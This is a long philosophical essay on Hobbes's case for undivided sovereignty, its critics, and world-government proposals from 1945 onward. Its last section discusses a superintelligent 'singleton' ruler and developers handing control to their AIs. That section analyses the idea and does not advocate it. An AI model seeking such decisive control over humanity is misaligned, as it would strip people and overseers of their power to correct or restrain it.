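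Hobbes also describes how a limit can lead to war years after a ruler accepts it. To gain the crown, a man accepts less power than ruling requires. Later an emergency forces him to take the power back, which looks like a crime and gives his subjects a reason to rebel. Foreign rulers are glad to help them, since few miss a chance to weaken a neighbour. Hobbes's examples are Thomas Becket, whom the Pope supported against Henry II, and the English barons, whom the French supported against King John.

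In Chapter XXIX Hobbes also describes "mixed monarchy", in which an assembly controls taxation, one man commands the army, and laws need the agreement of both and of a third body. He calls this three factions rather than one government. He compares it to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side, and says the comparison would have been exact if a third had been growing out of the other side.

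### Constitutions that divide power

The United States constitution comes close to the divided government Hobbes described. Congress raises money, the president commands the armed forces, and new laws normally need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Independent courts judge disputes about the law. On Hobbes's account, this arrangement should have been in constant danger of collapsing into war, but it has lasted since 1789.

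The American Civil War of 1861–65 supports Hobbes's fear of leaving supremacy undecided between two levels of government much better than his fear of separate branches. The war was partly about whether a state could leave the union, and the two sides recognised no common judge on that question. They were the national government and the southern states, however, and the president, Congress and the courts did not take up arms against one another. Hobbes's fear of separate branches gets some support from a dispute in 1861, when the chief justice ruled that President Lincoln had no power to suspend the right of prisoners to a court hearing. Lincoln, who had the army, continued to suspend it.

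The outcome was different in 1974, when the Supreme Court, which has no troops, ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. He obeyed, although the recordings were so damaging that he resigned sixteen days after the ruling.

Hobbes expected people to object that subjects had never acknowledged such unlimited power in practice. In Chapter XX he replies by asking where a kingdom has long been free from civil war. He adds that if everybody in the world built houses on sand, it would not follow that they should. He thinks building a state depends on rules, as geometry does, and not on practice alone, as tennis does. In Chapter XXX, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, he says that people who had never seen a lasting house would be wrong to conclude that nobody could build one.

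These replies work against the objection that nobody has tried absolute sovereignty. They are much weaker against the objection that a state has broken Hobbes's rules and still survives. His claim that divided power leads to war is a prediction about what people will do, and he supports it with examples from Rome, Athens and England, so later examples can count against it.

The regress also doesn't establish Hobbes's conclusion that one body must have the final decision in every dispute. Even if he is right that every dispute needs somebody whose decision is final, a legislature could make the final decision on taxes and a court the final decision on criminal guilt.

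Hobbes could answer that someone must decide which disputes belong to which body, and that whoever does so is sovereign. In many countries a court decides this, but it cannot raise an army, set taxes or do whatever it thinks necessary for peace, all rights that Hobbes's sovereign must have. The court's decisions are final only because the other branches comply.

Hobbes could instead look for the sovereign behind the constitution, as he did with Sparta, and find it in those who can amend the document. In the United States, an amendment usually takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. He could then still claim that every country has a sovereign, but he would have to give up most of his practical conclusion. If an absolute sovereign can consist of scattered bodies that rarely act together, people can have one and still live under a president, a legislature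 and courts with limited powers.

### What subjects may refuse

Hobbes does limit subjects' duty to obey, but not the sovereign's rights. In Chapter XXI he argues that nobody can validly promise not to defend their own body, so even someone the sovereign has justly condemned may resist the executioner. Subjects may also refuse an order to wound themselves or go without food or medicine, and need not confess to a crime unless they are sure of a pardon.

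The words of the covenant do not oblige a subject to kill anyone. Hobbes says that a subject who allows the sovereign to kill him has not promised to kill himself or his neighbour on command. A subject may refuse a dangerous order unless refusing would defeat the purpose of having a state. A frightened man may send a capable substitute to the army, but one who has enlisted or taken a soldier's pay must stay and fight. If the country needs everyone who can bear arms, they must all serve.

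Hobbes says no subject may resist the sovereign to defend someone else, even an innocent person. But he makes an exception for rebels. If many people have already committed a crime for which they all expect to be executed, they may join together to defend their lives until the sovereign offers them a pardon.

None of these liberties obliges the sovereign to hold back. A condemned man may fight for his life, and the sovereign may still have him killed, without either doing the other an injustice.

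Subjects also owe the sovereign no obedience once it can no longer protect them. Hobbes's reason is that "the end of obedience is protection". A captured soldier may become the enemy's subject in return for his life and liberty. If a defeated monarch submits to the victor, the monarch's subjects must submit too.

### The monarch's interest

A sovereign without legal limits might still have good reasons to rule well. Hobbes assumes in Chapter XIX that rulers usually put their private interest before the public's when the two conflict, so he prefers monarchy, where he thinks they conflict least. He argues that no king can be rich, glorious or safe if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight. A corrupt member of an assembly, by contrast, may gain more from treachery or a civil war than from the country's prosperity.

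Hobbes adds that a monarch can take advice in secret from anyone with relevant knowledge and cannot disagree with himself, whereas an assembly may reverse a decision because a few members stayed at home. He admits that a monarch may ruin a subject to enrich a favourite, which he calls "a great and inevitable inconvenience", and that the crown may pass to an infant. He replies that assemblies have more favourites to satisfy, and that they can no more reject the advice of their own majority than a child can reject the advice he is given.

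The argument from interest is plausible, but a simple example with illustrative numbers shows its limit. Suppose people grow less when the ruler takes a larger share of the harvest.

| Share the ruler takes | Total harvest | Ruler's income | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 110 | 22 | 88 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 8 |

A selfish ruler who understands these numbers will not take 80%, because ruining the farmers also reduces the ruler's own income. Hobbes is right to that extent. But the ruler will choose 40%, even though the subjects would be much better off at 20%.

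The argument also gives more protection to subjects as a body than to any one of them. A king hardly becomes poorer by having one subject killed, as David did with Uriah. He may become safer by weakening a rich or popular subject, and Hobbes warns in Chapter XXIX that popular men are a danger to the state. The argument also assumes that the ruler needs the subjects' labour and strength, which a machine sovereign might not.

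### Locke's lions

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that absolute monarchy does not take people out of the state of nature. He says people leave that condition because everyone in it judges their own case, and they need a known authority to which anyone can appeal after suffering an injury. An absolute prince judges his own quarrels with his subjects, so he and they are still in the state of nature with each other, but he is now much stronger.

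Locke writes in section 93 that to accept such a ruler, people would have to be so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes "but are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He also answers the argument from interest. He agrees that an absolute ruler will stop subjects from harming one another, but says an owner does the same with working animals, out of love for himself and the profit they bring.

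Part of this would not trouble Hobbes, whose earlier works openly left the sovereign with the natural right to act on private judgment. His best reply is to ask who will decide when the ruler has become a lion. According to Mack's *An Introduction to the Political Thought of John Locke*, Locke held that a government forfeits its authority when it violates its subjects' rights or fails to protect them, and that they may then resist and replace it. Subjects will disagree about whether the government has forfeited its authority, and Hobbes would say that they are then back at war.

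Hobbes would also deny that the lion is the greater danger, because he thought even a bad ruler does less harm than a civil war, in which everyone is exposed to attack by everyone else. But which is likely to do more harm depends on the ruler and the war. A mild tyranny is better than a long civil war, but a ruler set on exterminating part of the population may be worse than a short war.

Hobbes's own premises support Locke's argument here. A single subject facing a ruler with an army has lost most of the rough equality people have in the state of nature, and may not lawfully defend anyone else. Locke's remedy was to place lawmaking in "collective bodies of men", whose members must obey the laws they make. This gives lawmakers a reason to avoid oppressive laws even when no judge can punish them, though it doesn't remove the problem of the final judge.

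### Hampton's objection

Locke rejects Hobbes's conclusion because of what an absolute ruler might do. In *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument* (1987), the philosopher Jean Hampton argues that the conclusion does not follow from Hobbes's premises, which she does not dispute.

The right of self-defence creates a problem for Hobbes's sovereign. Subjects cannot give up this right, and they owe obedience only while the sovereign protects them, so each subject must keep judging whether the sovereign is a protector or a threat. The sovereign's power consists of the strength of its subjects, who serve as soldiers, pay taxes and guard prisoners. If they obey only while they judge that obedience helps them survive, they have not handed over power for good, and the sovereign rules only as long as enough of them continue to support it.

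Jody Kraus, in *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993), describes a choice between two theories of the sovereign's power. In the *alienation theory*, subjects surrender all their rights and relate to the sovereign as slaves to a master. Hampton thinks Hobbes's account of self-defence rules this out, so she reconstructs a fallback position from neglected passages of his work. In this *agency theory*, the ruler is the subjects' agent and has only limited power.

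Some of Hobbes's contemporaries noticed the same weakness. Bishop Bramhall called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". Richard Cumberland, in a remark that Hampton uses to open her chapter, said that Hobbes offers kings royal gifts with one hand and stabs them in the heart with the other.

Hobbes could reply that the right to resist is too narrow to make the ruler anyone's agent. It covers only the defense of a subject's own life, and a person who uses it alone will face the combined strength of everybody else. Deserting the sovereign is safe only if many subjects do it at once, and each has reason to wait for the others. So a ruler may depend on general support and still have little to fear from any one subject. Hobbes could add that losing support is a misfortune that can happen to any ruler, and doesn't show that the subjects had a right to withdraw it.

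The reply explains how unpopular rulers can stay in power for decades. It is a weaker defense of unlimited authority, because Hobbes said that the duty to obey ends when protection ends, and he named no one other than the subjects who could judge when that had happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unsettled whether this defeats his theory.

In Chapter XXX, Hobbes comes close to admitting that the sovereign depends on other people's willingness to obey. He writes that fear of punishment cannot maintain the sovereign's rights, because people who reject those rights see punishment as an act of war and will resist it once they feel strong enough. He therefore wants the sovereign to set aside regular times for teaching people why they must obey. But if soldiers and officials need a shared belief to obey an absolute ruler, a different shared belief could lead them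 to enforce a limit on that ruler. For example, a court without an army can constrain a president if the president's soldiers expect one another to refuse orders to defy the court.

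## World government as Hobbes's argument applied to states

Hobbes thought every country needs an authority with the final word, but he never proposed one over the rulers of different countries. The Europe he knew had many sovereigns and no common power above them, and he argued that individuals without a common power end up at war. Anyone who uses his argument to defend a world state has to explain either why he was wrong not to extend it to states or what has changed since Leviathan was published in 1651.

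### Why Hobbes made an exception for kings

Hobbes compared kings to gladiators but exempted them from his argument, because an armed king keeps order at home. Farmers can expect to harvest what they plant even while two kings threaten each other.

Later scholars have added reasons for treating states differently from people. Hedley Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, takes one from Spinoza, who pointed out that a person must sleep, may fall ill and will grow old, whereas a state can defend itself without relying on any one member. A single blow can also kill a person, but Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, held that a war between states is always a series of blows, with time between them to reconsider, and that a defeated state can often recover. Bull adds that states are much less equal than people, since a great power has less to fear than a small one.

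These differences give moderates less reason to strike on slight suspicion. For much of history, a large state that suffered a surprise attack might lose a fortress or a province, but it could usually fight on. Its rulers could therefore live beside neighbours they did not trust.

The historian Noel Malcolm thinks inequality is the wrong explanation. In *What Hobbes Really Said* (The National Interest), he points out that Hobbes's weak people can kill the strong by forming alliances, and that weak states can form alliances too. On his reading, Hobbes never meant the comparison between people and states to be exact. People in the state of nature attack because their own lives are in danger. Once they have a sovereign, they are in less danger and have much less reason to threaten anyone abroad. In *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, Jaede (2015) also warns against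 taking the comparison too literally, as he thinks Hannah Arendt did when she concluded that Hobbes's states must keep expanding just to survive.

Hobbes expected rulers to cooperate. Malcolm collects his remarks in favour of foreign trade, safe passage for people who negotiate peace, and defensive leagues, which Hobbes called "not only lawful, but also profitable for the time they last". No common power enforces any of this, so Hobbes accepted an arrangement among states that falls between open conflict and a common ruler. This counts against the claim that promises are worth having only if a superior power enforces them.

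But his exception is a claim about how war affects ordinary people, and it was already doubtful when he made it. The Thirty Years' War, which ended three years before *Leviathan* appeared, killed several million people in central Europe, most of them through hunger and disease. Their rulers had forts and garrisons but did not uphold their subjects' industry. Hobbes could reply that the war began as a civil war within the Holy Roman Empire, but foreign kings did much to prolong it.

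### Whose safety counts

Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, argues that Hobbes's principles support world government, a conclusion Hobbes himself did not draw. Hobbes valued the state only because it protects individuals, so a Hobbesian should compare the present system of states with a world government and choose whichever keeps individuals safer. Sætra thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the slow response to climate change show that the present system fails this test.

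The political theorist Charles Beitz had argued that states differ from Hobbes's individuals in four ways: states have allies, are less equal, depend on one another, and have some means of enforcing agreements. Sætra replies that Hobbes's state of nature contains families and alliances, and that Hobbes thought some covenants there are binding, such as a promise to pay a ransom. On equality, he points out that modern weapons can destroy a whole state, and that an assassin can kill the leaders who decide on war.

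Bull agrees with part of this. He finds nothing in Hobbes's theory that gives people a reason to prefer their own sovereign to a foreign one, or to resist a conqueror who was about to unite the world and could protect them. But he doubts that Hobbes's premises require a contract among states, because people form a state partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and humanity as a whole has none.

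Sætra is right that Hobbes judged governments by what they do for individuals. But Hobbes's exception for kings already applies that test, because it concerns the subjects' industry and not the glory or survival of the state, so shifting attention from states to individuals does not overturn it. Sætra also has to show that armed states now leave their people in something like the misery of the state of nature. The war in Ukraine strongly supports this claim for people there, but much less for people in countries at peace. Sætra also admits that a world state might be too large to govern, and that trying to create one could be more dangerous than the system it replaced.

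### What the atomic bomb changed

Nuclear weapons gave world federalists a much stronger reply to Hobbes. Frontier forts could keep an invading army away from the harvest, but they could not stop a bomber, or later a missile, from destroying a city far inland. If sovereigns can no longer protect their subjects from other sovereigns, the reason for leaving states in a state of nature disappears. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987), named this the Nuclear World Government Argument and described it as an international analogue of Hobbes's argument.

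Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, made one of the best-known cases for world government in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), which came out a few weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Reves argued that war has a single cause, contact between sovereign groups with no law above them. Cities and feudal lords had stopped fighting one another when a higher authority took over their sovereignty, he argued, and nations would stop in the same way.

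A reviewer in The Spectator (1947) noted that the book became a great success only after Hiroshima, and suspected that readers moved by fear and guilt had found a scapegoat in the nation-state. The book's theory that national sovereignty causes war is too simple. No court can compel Canada and the United States to settle a quarrel, yet they have long lived in peace, while the American Civil War broke out under a common constitution.

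Albert Einstein reached a similar conclusion. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported his view that war is inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations exist, and his proposal that the United States entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government. Two years later, in his open letter *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947, reprinted in The Mahurangi Magazine), he argued that because no reliable authority stands above states, even responsible leaders must act as if war will eventually come. Each precaution they take then adds to the general fear. This is Hobbes's account of diffidence, although Einstein does not mention him.

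Einstein wanted voters to elect the delegates to the General Assembly directly. He also wanted the Assembly to stay in session and have authority over the Security Council, where the great powers had a veto. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after sincere efforts to persuade it, he thought the other countries should go ahead without it. Their partial world government should cover at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas, so that it would be strong enough to give up military secrecy. It should admit outside observers, remain open to new members on equal terms, and never act as an alliance against the rest of the world.

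Four Soviet scientists replied with an open letter called "Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions", which EHRI's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists* catalogues together with Einstein's answer. They argued that a world government would be a cover for the capitalist monopolies' drive for world supremacy, and that peoples who had fought for their independence should not give it up. Einstein answered that they opposed anarchy in economic life but defended it between states. He also did not think capitalism explained the rivalry, and had written in his own open letter of 1947 that the two powers would face similar strains even if both were capitalist or both communist.

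Einstein's answer addresses the cause of the conflict better than it addresses the Soviet scientists' fear. Even if he was right that anarchy makes any two great powers rivals, the weaker power would still have reason to ask who would hold most of the seats, staff the inspectorate and command the army. A partial government that covered two-thirds of the world's industry would have looked to Moscow much like an alliance, whatever its founders intended.

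Nuclear weapons can also make peaceful agents more secure or less so, depending on how well each side can strike back. If a surprise attack could destroy the rival's whole arsenal, the two sides would be in the assurance game with a strong first strike, where even a 3% risk of attack is enough to justify striking. But if both sides could retaliate after any first strike, the attacker would face ruin too. In the formula *a*/(*a* + *b*), the loss from attacking a peaceful rival, *a*, might then be 8, and the extra harm of being caught unprepared, *b*, only 1. The risk of attack needed to justify striking would rise to 8/9, or about 89%.

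Federalists making their case in 1945 had good reason to expect something closer to the dangerous version. The superpowers were closer to the safer version once both had missiles that could survive a first strike. Bull observed in 1981 that the fear of death had so far frozen the nuclear powers in their gladiators' posture, without pushing them to look for a way out of it.

### Ownership, inspection and punishment

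The first official plan was meant to remove the danger from atomic energy without creating a world government. In early 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, deputy to the US secretary of state, worked on it with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist.

In their report, published that March, Acheson and Lilienthal argued that ordinary inspection was weak because the same uranium and plants can serve a power station or a bomb. If every country could own them on a promise of peaceful use, inspectors would have to judge each country's intentions. They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own or manage the mines and plants that could contribute to a bomb. Countries would keep safer work, such as running small research reactors and using isotopes in medicine.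 Any nationally run enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not need to determine its purpose.

The Authority would also spread its plants among different countries. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but everyone would notice, and the other countries would have plants of their own and time to respond. The report did not provide for punishment. It offered a clear and early warning, which in Hobbes's terms suits parties who prefer peace and lack only confidence in one another.

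President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for offences that included possessing a bomb, separating material for one and seizing the Authority's plants. The two features that mattered most to Moscow, as Craig describes them in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, were that no member could veto Security Council action against a violator, and that the United States would surrender nothing until a thorough inspection system was in place.

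Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order a few days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and the veto would remain. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The dispute fits Hobbes's second law of nature, that people should lay down their rights only when others will do the same, because anyone who did so alone would "expose himself to Prey".

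On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report that adopted the main American proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed action by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The vote also illustrated how the Soviet Union could be outvoted without a veto, since only Poland had sided with it on a commission made up of the eleven Security Council members and Canada. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

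Craig thinks the plan could not have succeeded. Stalin would have had to open his country to mainly Western inspectors and stop his atomic project while the United States kept its bombs. American leaders had recently discovered Soviet atomic spies and were just as unwilling to take the risk. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff said even a 99% guarantee against cheating would not be enough.

Craig concludes that neither power would disarm under anything weaker than an authoritative world government. The record supports him about the weaker schemes, but it does not show that either power would have accepted a world government. Stalin's main objection was over who would run the Authority, and he would have had more reason to object to a world government with an army. An international body must be able to stop cheating to offer any security, but one that strong frightens whichever side does not expect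 to control it.

### Two designs for a world state

Federalists disagreed about how much a world government should do. Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, chaired a committee of scholars who thought a world government could not keep the peace without also pursuing justice. Their *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948) traced war to competition between national states and declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race.

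Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, proposed a narrower scheme in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They rewrote the UN Charter to create an authority that would disarm every country and keep it disarmed. Countries would retain nearly all other powers, but Clark and Sohn included a fund for poorer nations because they thought extreme inequality would endanger the peace.

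| | Chicago draft, 1948 | Clark and Sohn, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Main powers | World taxes and money, trade, migration, peace between states | Disarmament, inspection, policing, and limited taxes to pay for them |
| Representation | A convention with about one delegate per million people | A General Assembly in which each country has 1 to 30 seats, depending on population |
| Lawmaking and executive | A council of 99 and a president, both elected by the convention | The Assembly makes the laws and elects an executive council with no veto |
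| Armed force | Forces under a Chamber of Guardians, chaired by the president | A standing force of up to 600,000 and a reserve of up to 1.2 million |

Representation was a problem for both plans. Under the Chicago rule, Americans would have elected only about 6% of the delegates in 1948. The draft reduced the effect by grouping the world into nine regions and giving each nine seats on the council, with 18 more for the world at large. Clark and Sohn gave China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States 30 seats each. This treated the two superpowers equally but gave a Chinese voter far less weight than an American one.

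Clark and Sohn tried to solve the problem of who disarms first by having everyone disarm together. After a period of preparation, each country would cut a tenth of its original forces every year for ten years, while inspectors checked each stage. This works reasonably well for armies, since a country that secretly keeps a few battalions gains little. It works less well for nuclear weapons, because a state that hid 1% of its 5,000 warheads would still have 50 when everyone else had none, enough to destroy the largest cities of any rival.

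The world force would not normally carry nuclear weapons, but Clark and Sohn allowed the United Nations to keep some in reserve, for the Assembly to release if a state used such weapons or was about to use them. Their authority would then have had to wage nuclear war, which it was founded to prevent. Bull sees a related problem with complete disarmament, because every country would still need police to keep order at home, and its neighbours would have to treat those police as a possible army. Clark and Sohn wanted strict limits on the number and weapons of national police, which would reduce the danger but give the inspectors more to verify.

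In an article of November 1947, quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Einstein said that no country should be free to leave a world government once it had joined, and accepted that this made civil war possible. A league avoids civil war over secession by letting its members leave. But a member that leaves can rearm, so a world government that permitted secession could not guarantee lasting disarmament.

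Hobbes would have asked who decides whether an order from such a government falls within its limited powers. In both designs a world court would decide. Like the US Supreme Court, it would depend on the obedience of people it did not command, in this case the officers and soldiers of the world force. The main question for the federalists' critics became whether people from rival nations could share that kind of loyalty.

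### Support in principle

For a few years many Americans favoured the idea. In 1946 Gallup asked whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States, and 54% said yes, while 24% said no. But when Gallup asked in August 1945 who should control the atomic bomb, more than 70% wanted the United States to keep control, and fewer than one in six chose the UN Security Council. Although the questions differ and were asked a year apart, the answers suggest that people found it easier to support a common power in general than to hand over the weapon it would need.

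In June 1949 members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution to make developing the United Nations into a world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. The federation would have "defined and limited powers adequate to preserve peace". The resolution had 111 sponsors, about a quarter of the House, including the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. About 20 of the 96 senators backed a matching resolution.

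Congress held hearings on the resolution but never adopted it. The Korean War began in June 1950, and the United States was soon fighting China as well as North Korea. Several state legislatures that had endorsed world federation withdrew their support. Even if the resolution had passed, it would only have stated an aim, without creating an authority, giving up any weapons or settling whether to go ahead without the Soviet Union.

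### Whether a government can create its own community

Reinhold Niebuhr, the Protestant theologian and realist, attacked the federalists in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He argued that nobody can create a government simply by deciding to have one, and that a government has only a limited ability to unite the people under it. Police can restrain a few lawbreakers because most people already obey, but if half the population rejects the government, the police become one side in a civil war.

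Niebuhr thought people obey a government because they already belong to a community, held together by things like language, shared experience and habits of trust. The Americans who wrote the constitution of 1787, for example, had already fought a war together. He saw some beginnings of a world community in trade and in a widespread sense of obligation to other people, but thought them much too weak to support a common government. He also rejected the federalists' hope that fear of the bomb would unite humanity. He wrote that peoples had often united against a common enemy, but never in history because they feared each other.

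This directly contradicts Hobbes, because mutual fear brings people together in his covenant. He thought the sovereign creates the community, while Niebuhr thought government depends on an existing community.

The Chicago federalists replied that a government and a community grow together. Common courts, taxes and elections give people shared business and a reason to trust one another, so there was no point in waiting for a complete world community, which only common institutions could produce. Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, the committee's secretary, summed up their position by saying that world government is necessary and therefore possible. This is a poor argument, since a patient may need a drug that does not exist. Supporters of a limited authority argued more convincingly that people who agree on little else can agree that they do not want to die in a nuclear war. They added that a body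 that only prevents such a war needs much less common feeling than one that redistributes wealth or controls migration.

Common government can strengthen a community, but it does not do so reliably. Switzerland adopted a federal constitution in 1848, a year after a short civil war, and the federation has held together people who speak four languages, though its cantons had already been allied for centuries. Yugoslavia had common institutions for most of the period from 1918 to 1991 and then broke apart in war. A limited world authority would face its hardest test when a great power refused to disarm. Soldiers from many countries would then have to risk nuclear war for an institution to which they might feel little loyalty.

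Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, another leading realist, later found themselves closer to the federalists than they had expected. *Who's Afraid of Atomic Bombs?* (Grieve-Carlson, 2007), a review of Craig's *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003), traces this change. Both men supported building the hydrogen bomb and were drawn for a time to the idea of a limited nuclear war. But their own theory implied that such a war would not stay limited. Realists hold that a state puts its survival first, so a state losing a limited war would use larger weapons to avoid defeat. If nuclear war could not stay limited, no cause could justify fighting one, and realists could no longer treat war as the last resort of policy.

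Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament amounted to creating a world government. By 1960, as Craig recounts, he wanted to merge all national sovereignties into one state that would hold the most destructive weapons. Yet he thought the superpowers would have to settle their contest for power before they could disarm. He considered surrender and a war of conquest unacceptable, and Russell's earlier proposal to coerce the Soviet Union would have risked such a war. That left diplomacy and arms control in the meantime.

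The realists' case for a world state depends on deterrence failing sooner or later. A low risk becomes serious if it lasts long enough. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 10%. Nobody knows the real figure, and it probably changes with the weapons and the people in charge. The calculation also leaves out the risk of building a world state, which could be much higher for a few years than the risk of leaving things alone.

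Kenneth Waltz, a younger realist, accepted that only a power above states could abolish war. But he thought such a power was unlikely to appear, and Grieve-Carlson explains how Waltz came to prefer a world in which nuclear-armed states deter one another. Waltz shared Morgenthau's view that anarchy was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether states could manage the danger.

### Wendt's forecast

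Alexander Wendt, a political scientist, argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that the obstacles to a world state would not last. Craig lists the four features of the state Wendt had in mind: a monopoly of organised force, acceptance of that monopoly as legitimate, sovereignty over all its subjects, and the ability to act as a single agent. Wendt guessed that it might take a century or two to appear.

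Wendt combined the fear of destructive weapons with a motive close to Hobbes's glory. He argued that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals and will fight when others refuse. Under anarchy, these struggles become more damaging over time, because states without a common power over them keep developing deadlier weapons.

Wendt described five stages, the first four of which break down because each leaves some demand for recognition unprotected. States begin with no rules between them. They learn to respect one another's sovereignty, though they still fight limited wars. They then stop using war to settle disputes, but have no protection if one of them breaks the rule. Next they promise to defend one another, but any state can still withdraw its promise. Only the fifth stage, a world state, makes the protection binding. Wendt admitted that great powers would resist, but he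 expected them to find it harder to ignore weaker groups as destructive technology spread.

Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that a fixed destination leaves too little room for human choice. The objection had particular force because Wendt was famous for arguing that the effects of anarchy depend on what states make of it. Wendt replied that people could choose the route and the speed, and that a world state might collapse and form again, but that neither would change where the process tends to end.

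Wendt's theory also has trouble with nationalism. Many peoples have sought recognition by founding their own states, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193. Wendt could answer that a federal world state would let nations keep their identities while it took control of organised violence. That is possible, but the wish for recognition does not itself push people toward it, since a nation may feel more respected with its own army than with a small share of the votes over a world state's army.

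Wendt considered the problem that worried Bull and Niebuhr, that humanity has no outside enemy to unite it. He suggested that a world state could define itself against its own violent past. The European Union offers some support for this idea, since its founders appealed to the memory of two world wars. But its members have kept their own armies, and France has kept its nuclear weapons.

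## The case for a single superintelligent ruler

The world federalists wanted a common power mainly to prevent war. Bostrom would give a singleton the broader task of solving coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He lists four. A human world government might solve them too, so the case for an AI ruler needs a further argument, which other writers supply.

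### Arms races and the race into space

The argument that a singleton would end arms races is almost the same as Hobbes's argument for a sovereign. In an arms race, each state builds weapons because it expects its rivals to build them. A state that stops alone saves money but becomes vulnerable to the others. Bostrom adds that the race wastes resources even if no war follows. A singleton would prevent anyone else from building the weapons, so each state could stop without trusting the rest.

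*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* applies similar reasoning to the race to develop AI. A developer might hand control to its own AIs because it fears that a rival is about to build a dangerous one. The essay suggests that progress might then slow down within weeks, rather than speed up as many people expect, because AIs that shared human values would fear that rapid progress could cause human extinction. But the human developers already had that fear. If they kept going because of a rival, an AI in charge of their company would face the same rival, and could safely slow down only by stopping the other company or reaching an agreement with it.

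Colonists racing for space may waste resources even if they don't fear one another. Suppose two groups want the same star system. Both would save fuel by travelling slowly, but the slower group arrives second and gets nothing, so each burns far more than it needs to. Bostrom cites a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that such a race would burn up the "cosmic commons", the resources of space that nobody yet owns. A singleton could remove the reason to hurry by assigning territory before anyone set out.

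Hobbes's theory covers part of this, since competition for gain is one of his causes of quarrel and his sovereign makes the rules of property. But his sovereign can send officers after a thief, and a departed ship is much harder to catch. If a ship leaves Earth at half the speed of light, ten years ahead of a pursuer travelling at 60% of it, the ship will be 30 light-years away when the pursuer catches up. A singleton would therefore need to control departures or exist before the race began.

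### Inequality and selection

The third problem begins when one state, group or person gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Superintelligence could provide such a lead. Everyone races for it because whoever comes second may lose everything, and dropping out only improves rivals' chances. The winner could then harm the rest of humanity or take most of its resources.

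Hobbes's argument assumes rough equality, so it applies to this race only until somebody wins. After that, the winner has little to fear, and if the losers submit, Hobbes would call the winner their sovereign by acquisition. Bostrom accepts that the winner might itself form a singleton, and he proposes creating a better one first, which could share the benefits more equally. A singleton's supremacy alone does not solve this problem, because the danger is itself a supreme power.

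An AI that obeys its owners would not help either, because if its owner is a dictator, it makes the dictator stronger. The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The estimate rests largely on gut feeling, so the exact number is unreliable. To solve the inequality problem, a singleton would have to be aligned with humanity as a whole.

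Evolutionary pressure, the last of the four, can operate without fear or hostility. Suppose that 99% of a population are musicians, who work for part of the day and spend the rest on things they enjoy. The other 1% are strivers, who work all the time and spend everything they earn on producing more strivers. If the musicians grow by 2% a year and the strivers by 3%, the strivers will be in the majority after about 470 years. If both groups are computer programs that can copy themselves, and grow by 20% and 30% a year, it takes about 57 years. In both cases, the musicians lose their majority without being attacked and without making a mistake by their own standards.

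No musician can stop this alone. A musician who works harder to keep up gives up the music that needed protecting, and one who keeps playing leaves fewer successors. Hobbes's penalty for attackers doesn't help because no one is attacking. Bostrom's singleton would instead change the *fitness function*, which determines which traits help their owners multiply. It might tax the strivers until they and the musicians multiplied at the same rate, or limit how many copies anyone could make.

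Bostrom claims only that there is no firm reason to think evolution will always push in desirable directions, which leaves open how likely the bad directions are. His remedy also demands much more of a ruler than keeping the peace does. The ruler has to decide which traits deserve protection and keep enforcing that decision for as long as the evolutionary pressure lasts. If it chooses the wrong traits, it will reshape the whole population around them.

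### The vulnerable world

The closest modern restatement of Hobbes is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left its *semi-anarchic default condition*. He sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

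- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

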